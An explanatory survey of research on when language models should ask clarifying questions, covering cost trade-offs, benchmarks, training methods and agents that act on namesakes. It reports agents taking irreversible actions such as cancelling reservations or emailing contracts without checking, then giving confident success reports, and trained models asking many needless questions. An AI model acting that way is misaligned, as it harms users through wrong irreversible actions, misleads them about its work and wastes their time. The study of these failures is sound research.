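Always stating the assumption is the best policy here, and asking every time is the worst. The total for stating the assumption leaves out the effort of reading it, but adding 0.05 per reply would raise that total only to 14.8. If the ten doubtful requests involved irreversible actions with a harm of 100 each, the total for those requests alone would be 400 with stated assumptions, compared with 10 for asking.

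The main unknown is how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per question, as did Khebour and Krishnaswamy, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based the penalty on word counts in their question-answering test. The fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, but a fixed penalty counts them the same. Dong and colleagues leave better estimates of users' effort to future research.

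## What a good clarifying question contains

A good clarifying question separates the candidates, and the user can answer it. Suppose a user asks where Maria Lopez studied, and the model has found six people with that name, all equally likely. Three are surgeons and three are architects. Five live in Spain and one in Chile. All six have different birth dates.

Information gain measures how much a reply would narrow the choice:

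gain = log₂ n − Σ (nᵥ / n) log₂ nᵥ

Here n is the number of candidates, nᵥ is the number that fit reply v, and the sum runs over the possible replies. The first term is the uncertainty before the reply (log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, for six people), and the sum is the average uncertainty after it.

| Question about | How it splits the six | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 3 and 3 | 2.58 − log₂ 3 | 1 bit |
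| Country | 5 and 1 | 2.58 − (5/6) log₂ 5 | 0.65 bits |
| Birth date | 1 each | 2.58 − 0 | 2.58 bits |

If the model had to guess straight after the reply, asking about profession or country would be equally useful. Knowing the profession leaves three people, so the model has a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Knowing the country identifies the person one time in six and otherwise leaves five people, which also gives a one-in-three chance overall. Profession is the better question only if the model can ask again, because the answer never leaves more than three people.

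A birth date alone would identify the right person, but few people who ask where a stranger studied know her birthday. If a share k of users know it and the rest say they don't, the expected gain from asking is k × 2.58 bits. This is more than the gain from asking about a profession that everyone knows only if k is above 39%. If one user in ten knows the date, the gain is 0.26 bits, less than half the gain from asking about the country.

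The ranking of the questions also depends on how likely the user is to mean each person. If the user were as likely to mean the Chilean, an architect, as the other five combined, asking about country would yield 1 bit of information and asking about profession would yield 0.88.

### Four ways to ask

| Form | Example | Gain for six equally likely people |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Which Maria Lopez do you mean? | 0 to 2.58 bits |
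| Yes/no guess | Do you mean the heart surgeon in Madrid? | 0.65 bits |
| Short list | Do you mean the heart surgeon in Madrid, the architect in Seville, the architect in Chile, or someone else? | 1.79 bits |
| Provisional answer and question | The heart surgeon in Madrid studied in Salamanca. Did you mean a different Maria Lopez? | 0.65 bits |

*Asking Clarification Questions in Knowledge-Based Question Answering* (Xu et al., 2019) discusses the first three forms. An open question is easy to produce, but the user has to work out what was ambiguous. A yes/no guess lets the conversation continue if it is right but prolongs it if it is wrong. A list of candidates takes more work to prepare but usually establishes which one the user means in fewer turns.

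Open questions still make sense when the model has no candidates to offer. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 12,000 items, includes questions about things that don't exist. One is about the habitat of "inyidiidae", and the sample clarifying question is just a request for more information about the word.

Suppose a name could refer to several people, one of them a surgeon in Madrid. Answering provisionally about the surgeon gives the model no more information about whom the user meant than asking "Do you mean the surgeon in Madrid?", but a user who did mean the surgeon already has the answer.

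When a clarifying question lists candidates, each option needs a fact that is true of only that candidate and that the user is likely to recognise. Recognising "the architect in Seville" is easier than thinking of a useful detail unprompted. The facts can be of different kinds, such as one person's city and a book another person wrote.

### CLAQUA, Qulac and ClariQ

Xu and colleagues' CLAQUA dataset has nearly 40,000 examples. In 17,199 of them, the question names something that shares its name with another entry in a knowledge base. For example, "Midori" is both a web browser written in C and a Microsoft operating system written in M#. If a user asks which language Midori's source code uses, a good clarifying question offers "web browser Midori or operating system Midori". Annotators also had to mention what the user had asked about, so that the question wasn't just "A or B?".

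The best program at the time correctly judged whether these shared-name questions needed clarifying in 86.6% of cases. Writing the clarifying question was harder. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written version, the best program scored 24.0 for shared names and 45.0 for follow-up questions that left a name out. Xu and colleagues suggest that a shared name makes the distinguishing information hard to summarise. They also warn that a good question can score low on BLEU, because there are many ways to tell two things apart.

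Web search needed a different kind of dataset because a query may have many possible meanings. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, built Qulac from 198 search topics with 762 possible intentions. Paid workers read search results and wrote questions that an assistant might ask. Other workers were each assigned one intention and answered a question as a user with that intention would, or marked it "No answer" if they had not been given the information it asked for. This produced 10,277 question-answer pairs.

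*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, which extended Qulac to 298 topics and 3,304 questions. Annotators rated how much each request needed clarifying, from 1 ("What is average charitable donation?") to 4 ("I'm looking for information on worm").

To measure a question's value, both teams added the question and the user's reply to the search and checked whether the results improved. The table shows how often the top result was relevant.

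| Question asked | Qulac | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available | 14.5% | 0% |
| None | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| Chosen by the best trained model | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Best available | 38.2% | 42.8% |

Asking a badly chosen question gave worse results than asking none, and the trained models still fell far short of the best choice. In Qulac, the trained model's questions improved the results for 45% of the intentions and worsened them for 19%. The best and worst rows show the limits of performance because they come from picking questions after seeing how the search turned out, so no real system could count on matching the best row.

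### What users click and prefer

By 2019, Microsoft's search engine Bing was showing some users a "clarification pane" with a question and up to five clickable answers. For the query "trec", a suitable question would be whether the user means the Text Retrieval Conference or the Texas Real Estate Commission. The pane appeared above the ordinary results, so users got a provisional answer along with the question.

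In *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020) had 24 people use the clarification pane for their everyday searches for two weeks, and they rated it 9.14 out of 10. In an earlier round of five interviews, participants didn't feel that irrelevant panes had spoiled their search, perhaps because the page still showed good results. A chatbot that replies with only a question gives the user no results to fall back on.

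The wording of the question matters too. In a one-week experiment with 2.5 million users in each group, one group saw a question written for the query and the other saw the fixed title "select one to refine your search" above the options. The tailored question drew 48.57% more clicks.

Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, examined 74.6 million displays of the clarification pane. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about [query]?" Panes with two options did slightly worse than those with three to five, possibly because two options often didn't cover every meaning of the query.

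The click rate for "What are you trying to do?" was about 500% higher than for questions of the form "Which … do you mean?". Panes for ambiguous queries, which could refer to different things, such as namesakes, drew less than half as many clicks as panes for queries about one thing with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that most users skip the question because one meaning often dominates and the top result already covers it.

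In Qulac, by contrast, the best question improved the results more for ambiguous queries than for queries with several aspects. Qulac gives every meaning its own test case, however rarely real users intend it. Together, the two findings suggest that a question about namesakes helps most people little but greatly helps the minority who want the less famous person. A low click rate is therefore weak evidence that the question is useless.

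*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced CAmbigNQ, a dataset that pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with a clarifying question. The clarifying questions have a fixed form, as in "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" For 100 of the ambiguous questions, three annotators chose between answering a clarifying question first and receiving the answers to every reading at once. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the full list of answers in 33%, with no majority in the rest.

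People who preferred the clarifying question called it concise and easy to use, while those who preferred the full list found it more specific. All three annotators chose the list only when there were at most three readings. But they were judging sampled questions and didn't need the answers themselves. They also couldn't choose a single answer with a stated assumption, which many users may well want.

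### Fluent questions that don't narrow the choice

A grammatical, polite question can still fail to clarify which entity the user means. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test, a customer could have meant several pairs of jeans. In one reply, the untrained model picked a pair without saying so, gave the price and asked whether the customer wanted to add the jeans to the cart.

| Questions from Qwen2.5-7B | Average gain | Ruled out no item | Asked about the most useful attribute |
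|---|---|---|---|
| Without training or instructions | 0.13 bits | 87.5% | 13.1% |
| Trained to imitate a program that picks the best question | 1.54 bits | 1.5% | 88.1% |

The 87.5% figure is partly due to bad timing, because the model asked many of the questions when only one item was possible. About half also asked for something the model had already asked about or could have found in the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the strongest current models probably write better questions.

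Even the trained model's scores reveal little about whether a real customer could answer its questions. When a customer asked "How much does that one over there cost?" about one of 39 items, the imitation model asked for the item's customer rating, which cut the list to two. The scripted customer could supply the rating, but someone pointing across a shop almost certainly could not. BACE, the researchers' own method, asked whether the item was on the left or right, then whether it was at the top or bottom. A real customer could easily answer both questions, but the answers left ten items. BACE then wasted its last question by asking about left or right again, and guessed wrong.

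CAmbigNQ has the same problem in a question that human editors approved. For "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?", the clarifying question is "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?" Someone who doesn't know the chairman's name is unlikely to know his number. A trained model instead generated "2017 or 2012", the years two of the chairmen took office. Those options are probably easier to understand, but the automatic scoring marked them wrong because they didn't match the reference.

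### Missing, invented and revealing options

If a clarifying question's options leave out the person the user means, the user has to reject them all or pick a wrong one. Models often omit options. To build the CAmbigNQ dataset, researchers gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, every reading of each question and asked it to turn them into options. Editors still had to change the options in about half of the drafts. For "When did the £20 note come out?", the model offered series F and E but omitted a variant of series E.

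A smaller model that had to find the readings itself offered 2.0 options on average, compared with 3.4 in the human-checked questions. It offered 3.7 when given all the correct answers, so much of the shortfall came from failing to find the possible readings. CAmbigNQ's format also accepts only the listed options as replies. Adding "or someone else" lets the user say that the right person is missing.

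Some options in a clarifying question are wrong because the model made them up. CLAQUA has entries for two productions of the play *Come Back, Little Sheba*, from 1950 and 2008. When a user asked who directed the play, the model should have asked which year's production they meant. Instead, it offered "visual artist Claudia Coleman" and "Elmer Gantry", both unrelated to the question. Xu and colleagues attribute the error to the unfamiliar title.

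A subtler version of this error would combine two namesakes in one option, such as "the Berkeley statistician who won six basketball championships", which no user could sensibly choose. A developer can reduce both errors by having the model build each option from a single retrieved entry and then checking it against that entry.

Even accurate options in a clarifying question can do harm if they reveal private information. Suppose someone phones a clinic about Maria Lopez's appointment, and the clinic's assistant asks, "The Maria Lopez in the cancer unit or the one in the maternity ward?" The caller learns where two patients are being treated and may have no right to know about either. A yes/no guess, such as "Do you mean the one in the cancer unit?", also reveals private information. Even saying that the clinic has two patients with that name tells the caller about the second one.

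A clinic's assistant should ask the caller to supply an identifying fact. A birth date works well because patients know their own and the request reveals nothing about anyone else, though it would be a poor choice for a question about a stranger. It doesn't prove who is calling, so the clinic still needs its usual identity checks. For people in public sources, an occupation or a city is usually a safer label than an illness, a divorce or a criminal conviction, even if the more sensitive fact would distinguish the candidates just as well.

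## Training models to ask

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from comparisons of replies. A rater reads a conversation and picks the best of two or more possible next replies, and the developer then adjusts the model to make replies like the chosen one more likely. Suppose a user asks, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" One reply gives 91.5, and another asks whether the user means the father or the son. The first looks complete, while the second contains no answer yet, and the rater never sees the answer it would have led to. A rater who thinks of the son will also find nothing wrong with 91.5.

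### How well established the explanation is

This account of why models guess is plausible but mostly inferred. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) introduce it with "we speculate". Two years later, Khebour and Krishnaswamy still qualify it with "possibly".

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *CollabLLM*. They trained the same model to help with document editing under six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply, and the other three also scored one to three simulated turns after it. The rewards that included later turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement with the user. But programs and a language model gave the scores, so the experiment shows that the time horizon matters but not what human raters do.

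They also describe one case of the predicted bias. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and another first asked about the user's preferences. A judge that scored helpfulness rated the code higher, although it was wrong for this user. The reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation was much higher for the question.

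Imitation may also be part of the cause. Human assistants rarely asked for clarification in the conversations that Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues examined, so a model trained to continue human text would seldom ask, even if it were never trained on raters' comparisons of its replies.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose delaying the judgement by one exchange. The method requires questions for which annotators have already listed several acceptable answers, as in AmbigQA.

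1. Treat each listed answer as a separate simulated user who wants that answer.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, have every simulated user reply, and let the model answer each of them.
4. Score each of the seven original replies by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

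The table applies this to Clay Matthews, with made-up replies.

| First reply | User who wants the father's total (69.5) | User who wants the son's total (91.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5 | Gets the wrong total | Gets the right total | 0.5 |
| Do you mean the father or the son? | Replies "the father", gets 69.5 | Replies "the son", gets 91.5 | 1.0 |
| Do you mean regular-season games only? | Replies "yes", gets 91.5 | Replies "yes", gets 91.5 | 0.5 |

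Someone who compared only the first replies might well have chosen 91.5. Once the next turn is simulated, the father-or-son question wins. The question about the regular season doesn't separate the two men, so it only ties with the direct answer and is not chosen.

The outcome also depends on what the model has learned. If it never learned the father's total and answers 91.5 to both users, the score for asking "father or son?" drops to 0.5 and the direct answer is preferred. That is sensible for a model that answers from memory, but a model that can search should still ask.

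The weakness of this scoring for namesakes is that it counts each listed answer as one user. If 95 of 100 real users mean the son, answering 91.5 satisfies 95% of them. Asking a clarifying question still scores higher, at 1.0, because the scoring penalizes questions only in a tie. A developer could weight each answer by the share of users who want it and deduct, say, 0.1 for each question. Asking would then score 0.90, below the direct answer's 0.95.

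The preferences then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that works on pairs of replies:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the winning reply and l the losing one. π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β multiplies the bracket. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the father-or-son question and halves that of "91.5", the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1. The formula uses only the pairs it receives, so if asking wins in nearly all of them, the model doesn't learn from the loss when to stop asking.

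Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. They scored systems by F1, which here compares a system's answers with those the simulated users wanted.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, preferences from a single-reply reward | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
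| Always asks, preferences from later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, no preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, preferences from later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-reply reward came from an existing model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. It helped little and made Llama 3 slightly worse. The experiment used it only to rank questions against other questions, so the result shows that it is poor at identifying useful questions, but not whether it scores guesses higher than questions.

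The large gains from always asking should be discounted somewhat. With Llama 2, the score rose 11.4 points on ambiguous questions, from 16.8 to 28.2, but it rose 12.9 points on clear questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, even though they leave nothing to clarify. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than clarification. The simulated user can see the right answer, and the researchers threw out only the replies that contained it word for word, so other replies could still give hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

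The version that chooses whether to ask is closer to what a product needs. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of the questions directly. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from random choices in the same proportions. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer would be right, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. It learned mostly when asking would help it, and much less which questions people consider ambiguous.

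### Training on a question paired with a guess

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) start from conversations already labelled with the right move, asking or answering. Their method, ACT, pairs the correct reply with one that makes the opposite move. If the correct reply is a question, a larger model writes a guess as the rejected reply.

These pairs change during training. At each step the model writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it is a question or an answer. If the model asked when it should have answered, or answered when it should have asked, the reply becomes the new loser. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. If that answer is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the new winner, and if not, it becomes the new loser.

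One test used questions about financial tables. When asked for a company's total liabilities, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the 2019 figure, $909. The model trained with ACT asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and gave $1,305. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed with only 50 training conversations. The first score averages the F1 for asking and the F1 for answering, so the rarer action counts as much as the more common one.

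| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen moves | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT with fixed pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the model's own replies, no simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation only slightly improved the model's score for deciding when to ask, from 81.4 to 82.2, but it helped the model use the user's reply. The decision improved mainly because the training pairs contrasted asking with answering and included the model's own mistakes.

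On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, ACT taught models much less about when to ask. It scored between 51.1 and 53.3, depending on the amount of data, while a model that never asked would score about 47. For a third test, the researchers altered clear database requests to make them ambiguous. After training on 250 conversations, both ACT and ordinary fine-tuning correctly chose whether to ask over 99% of the time. Such alterations probably leave traces that a model can learn to recognise, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would handle questions that people write themselves.

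### "Why can it fly?"

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) used a simpler kind of ambiguity. Each conversation mentions a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" The question could refer to the helicopter or the owl, but not the drum.

Before any training, the five models tested usually committed to one of the two meanings or explained both. On average, 78% of replies were plain answers. GPT-4o asked a clarifying question in about 5% of cases and Qwen3-32B in about 8%, though both often hedged with phrases like "if you mean the owl". When the user also requested simple language, the models hedged and asked far less, and plain answers rose to 97%. In English, the share of GPT-4o's replies that handled the ambiguity acceptably fell from 81% to 18%. People who need simpler text, such as children and language learners, would therefore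 get more guesses that aren't marked as guesses.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 1,388 pairs of replies. The rejected replies were Llama's own bad ones, and the preferred replies came from other models and named both things the user could have meant and nothing else. All the training questions were about flying, but the share of acceptable replies also rose from 13% to 96% on questions about other properties, such as what can swim or is made of wood.

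That score overstates the model's ability, because every clarifying question counts as correct and a model that only asked questions would score 100%. After training, 60% of the replies were clarifying questions, 36% hedged and 4% were plain answers.

After training, however, the model also often asked or hedged in clear conversations, where only one of the things mentioned, such as a helicopter and a drum, fits the question. It had answered such questions directly before. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from clear conversations. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more, which is an easy fix and the obvious one to try first.

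### Rewarding each turn

Preference pairs teach a model which of two replies is better, while reinforcement learning can score every turn. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built the AskBench benchmark from existing exam and reasoning questions. A language model removes or blurs important details in each question and writes a rubric listing what is now missing. During training, a second language model plays the user, reveals only what the trained model asks for, and grades each turn.

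| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

For the Clay Matthews question, the only item on the list would be which man the user means. Asking about it earns 1.0, and a correct answer afterwards earns another 1.0. A guess on the first turn gets −2.0, even if it is right. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test, by contrast, an immediate right answer was the best possible result.

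Scoring each turn solves a problem with GRPO, one of the methods in the shopping test, which gave every turn of a conversation the same credit, so a useful question counted as much as a redundant one. In one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed at least two. Imitation has a different weakness, since it penalizes an unneeded question as much as a wrong answer, regardless of how much each harms the user.

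Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their rubric rewards. "All details obtained" is the share of answered items for which the model obtained every detail on the list before answering.

| Model | Correct answers | All details obtained | Asked after learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| The same model, ordinary fine-tuning | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% |
| The same model, rubric rewards | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
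| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |

Gemini got more than half the items right but obtained all the missing details for only one in eight. Many of the removed details therefore can't have been essential, and a model that asked about them would have wasted the user's time. The reward still penalizes a model for answering early when the missing details are inessential.

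On another benchmark, IN3, the trained model asked for clarification on 94% of vague tasks, up from 65%. It also answered only 62.5% of clear tasks directly, down from 100%. The scores on clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests there may have been only eight such tasks, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. One would expect some drop, though, because the reward applied only to questions with something missing.

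Training this way did not damage the model's other abilities on the reported tests. Its score on a set of health conversations rose from 52.6 to 60.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of dialogues cut it to 24.7. But some of the improvements are hard to believe. A related model trained to correct false claims scored 99.2% on a medical exam test, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to question a user's claims can't give a model of this size that much medical knowledge. Overlap between training and test questions, or a lenient judge, could explain the score. The model that gave the rewards also graded the tests, although an outside judge confirmed that the trained model handled missing details better than the original.

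### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, needs no list of missing details. It scores a reply by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging the results:

reward(reply) = average of [task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement]

Task success might mean that the final code works. The length penalty, weighted by λ, counts the text that the user has to read and write, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A question improves the task success score only if the simulated user's reply leads to a better result within the next few turns, and a pointless question loses points for length. The engagement term could still favour a question that doesn't change the result.

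The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and mathematics. They then ran the only large test of these methods with real users, in which 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, though some people complained that it asked for information they had already given. Writing a personal statement involves many questions about the writer, so this is weak evidence that users would welcome a question about which Clay Matthews they mean.

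Wu and colleagues also tested the version trained on coding on Abg-CoQA, the passage questions on which ACT had learned little. The last two columns are calculated from their results, which imply that about 12% of the questions were ambiguous.

| Model | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions | Needed questions per 1,000 items | Needless questions per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
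| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 19 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 20 | 84 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 63 | 244 |

Training on code more than tripled the share of ambiguous questions about passages for which the model asked for clarification, so the habit of asking transfers between quite different tasks. The ability to judge when to ask transferred less well. About four in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were unnecessary, compared with two in three of GPT-4o's.

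### Whether the training carries over to names

None of these studies reports a separate score for namesakes. Namesakes are a minority of the AmbigQA questions that Zhang, Knox and Choi used. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 AskBench items with missing information and classed 11% of the removed details as entities. Quantities and constraints were more common.

The nearest evidence comes from words with several meanings, such as "bank". Ellinger and Groh asked their model to define such words without context, and counted how often it gave more than one meaning or acknowledged the ambiguity. Training raised that share from 15% to 98% in French and from 7% to nearly 100% in Russian. In English it was already 97%. So training on the pronoun "it" changed how the model treated ambiguous words in several languages, even though the training examples were mostly about flying animals and machines.

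Names may be harder than other kinds of ambiguity. A dictionary lists the meanings of "bank", and a conversation about a helicopter and an owl mentions both things that an ambiguous "it" could refer to. With a name, the model often has to recall that a second person exists, and it may recall only the more famous one. Training that rewards questions can't make a model suggest a namesake it has never encountered. It might also teach the model to ask "Which one?" about every personal name, since almost any name belongs to more than one person. A proper test would train a model on other kinds of ambiguity and then give it names in three situations: when two people with the name are similarly famous, when one is much more famous, and when the context makes clear who is meant.

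### Telling the model to ask

An instruction is much cheaper than training. Several of the studies tried both.

| Measure | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on AmbigQA, Llama 2 (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.6 | 24.3 |
| Correct answers with details missing (Zhao and colleagues) | 49.1 | 61.5 |
| Correct answers in mathematics conversations (Wu and colleagues) | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Choosing whether to ask about financial tables (Chen and colleagues) | 85.7 | 82.2 to 89.6 |

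The first row shows a model instructed to reason about whether the question was ambiguous. It did worse than deciding at random, which scored 23.4. The last row compares prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro with training a much smaller model on 50 to 250 conversations. The two approaches did about equally well, which matters to developers who can't train the strongest models themselves.

Instructions can also backfire. Ellinger and Groh told GPT-4o to resolve ambiguity with common sense first and to ask if any remained. Its acceptable replies in English fell from 81% to 44%, because about half the time it chose one of the two possible referents and ignored the other. Participants in Wu and colleagues' writing study spent longer with a model that had only been told to ask than with the original model, and one complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". GPT-5.4, a newer model, also repeated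 itself when Dutta and colleagues instructed it to ask.

Waiting for more capable models may not be enough either. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recent models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that they should carry out and one where they should refuse or ask. Models' ability to refuse or ask when they should was largely independent of their ability to complete tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

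### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models to ask clarifying questions "rather than guessing" when a request is "noticeably unclear". In 2025 it replaced this with guidance closer to weighing the downsides of asking against those of guessing. For a slightly ambiguous request, the model should give a safe guess and state its assumptions. It should lean towards asking first if a mistake would have serious consequences or the ambiguity is serious, and it should ask much less readily when a program rather than a person will read the reply.

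Under that guidance, as under the cost rule, the model would state its assumption when answering the football question and ask a clarifying question about the confidential file.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is less specific about asking questions. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". The constitution points out that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during long autonomous tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it continues working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse.

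Guidelines like these describe a company's aims, which training may not achieve. In Dutta and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without extra instructions did about as well as a model that always guessed.

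## Agents that act on the wrong person, file or account

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "send the contract to Alex" and has two contacts with that name, Alex Chen in the company's legal department and Alex Moreau at a supplier. The user means Chen, but the assistant assumes Moreau. A chatbot that makes this mistake only writes a sentence the user can correct, but an agent (a language model that can operate other software) emails the contract to Moreau. If it then reports "I've sent the contract to Alex", the user has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the supplier may already be reading the contract.

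When OpenAI tested Operator, its early web-browsing agent, on 100 sample tasks, it made a consequential mistake in 13% of them, according to Sherwood News. These included emailing the wrong person, but also other kinds of error, such as setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

### From a name to an action

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that other programs carry out. Each call includes arguments, the values that the tool needs. Sending the contract takes four steps:

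1. The model calls a contact search with the name "Alex".
2. The search returns one or more contact records.
3. The model copies an address from a record into the arguments of the email tool.
4. The email program sends the message.

The last step doesn't catch the mistake, because the program checks only whether the address is valid, and both addresses are. The mistake happens earlier. The search may return both contacts and the model may use the first, or the search may return only one, so the model has no record of the other. The model may also skip the search and make up a plausible address.

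### When the search hides a namesake

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured how much the search affects whether agents ask before acting. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations are under that name. Cancelling is irreversible, and the agent's instructions state only its role. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, averaged over the 16 tasks. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

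| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| First match, in a tool described as returning only the first | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| First match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| First match, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When only one reservation existed, the earlier models acted 80% of the time and the newest 96% to 100%. Each model acted at almost the same rate when a second reservation existed but the search silently dropped it. The newest models were careful once they had a clear sign of a second record. When given a count of two, they always opened the other record and then held back from acting.

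A better model can't make up for a search that hides a second matching record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools return the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent must act before asking at the same rate in both cases. Suppose one name in ten belongs to two equally likely contacts, and the search shows only the first. An agent that never asks picks the wrong person in 5% of requests, while one that always asks does so unnecessarily in 90%. Asking at random half the time halves both figures, but no policy can ask about the shared names more often than the others.

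Instructions have the same limit. Telling the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised reduced how often they acted from 54% to 9% when the search reported two records. But it also made most of them act at least 20 percentage points less often when there was only one record, and it didn't help them tell one record from two when the search hid the second.

Users can make this error more likely by confidently claiming that only one record exists. When the request ended with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", models that normally acted on a single record did so in 78% of runs despite a count of two, up from 65%. They handled claims about the record itself much better. When the user said that a folder was empty but its record showed one item, models deleted it or took a similar action in 28% of runs, down from 67%.

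Zhao and colleagues also altered tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the added customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

### Missing details and invented ones

A tool usually rejects a call that lacks a required argument, so a model has to supply something for the call to go through. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Ask* that models tend to make up the missing value. They attribute this to training on next-word prediction, but didn't test that explanation.

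To find out what users leave unclear, researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 online tools. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0% left out something necessary, such as the time for an alarm, and 11.3% contained a phrase that could refer to more than one thing. The rest contained errors or requested something the tools couldn't do. The researchers then built a benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, by introducing these faults into 200 clear instructions.

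With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o, now an old model, asked the expected question for 52% of instructions with missing information, but only 18% of those with several possible referents. Prompting it to check the request before every tool call and ask if necessary raised these figures to 90% and 80%. Even then, it made all the right calls for only 58% and 46% of the instructions, so it often made errors after asking the expected question.

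AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, tests newer agents. In the clear version of one task, the agent must find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the ticket. The other version omits the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes, so the agent should refuse or ask. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

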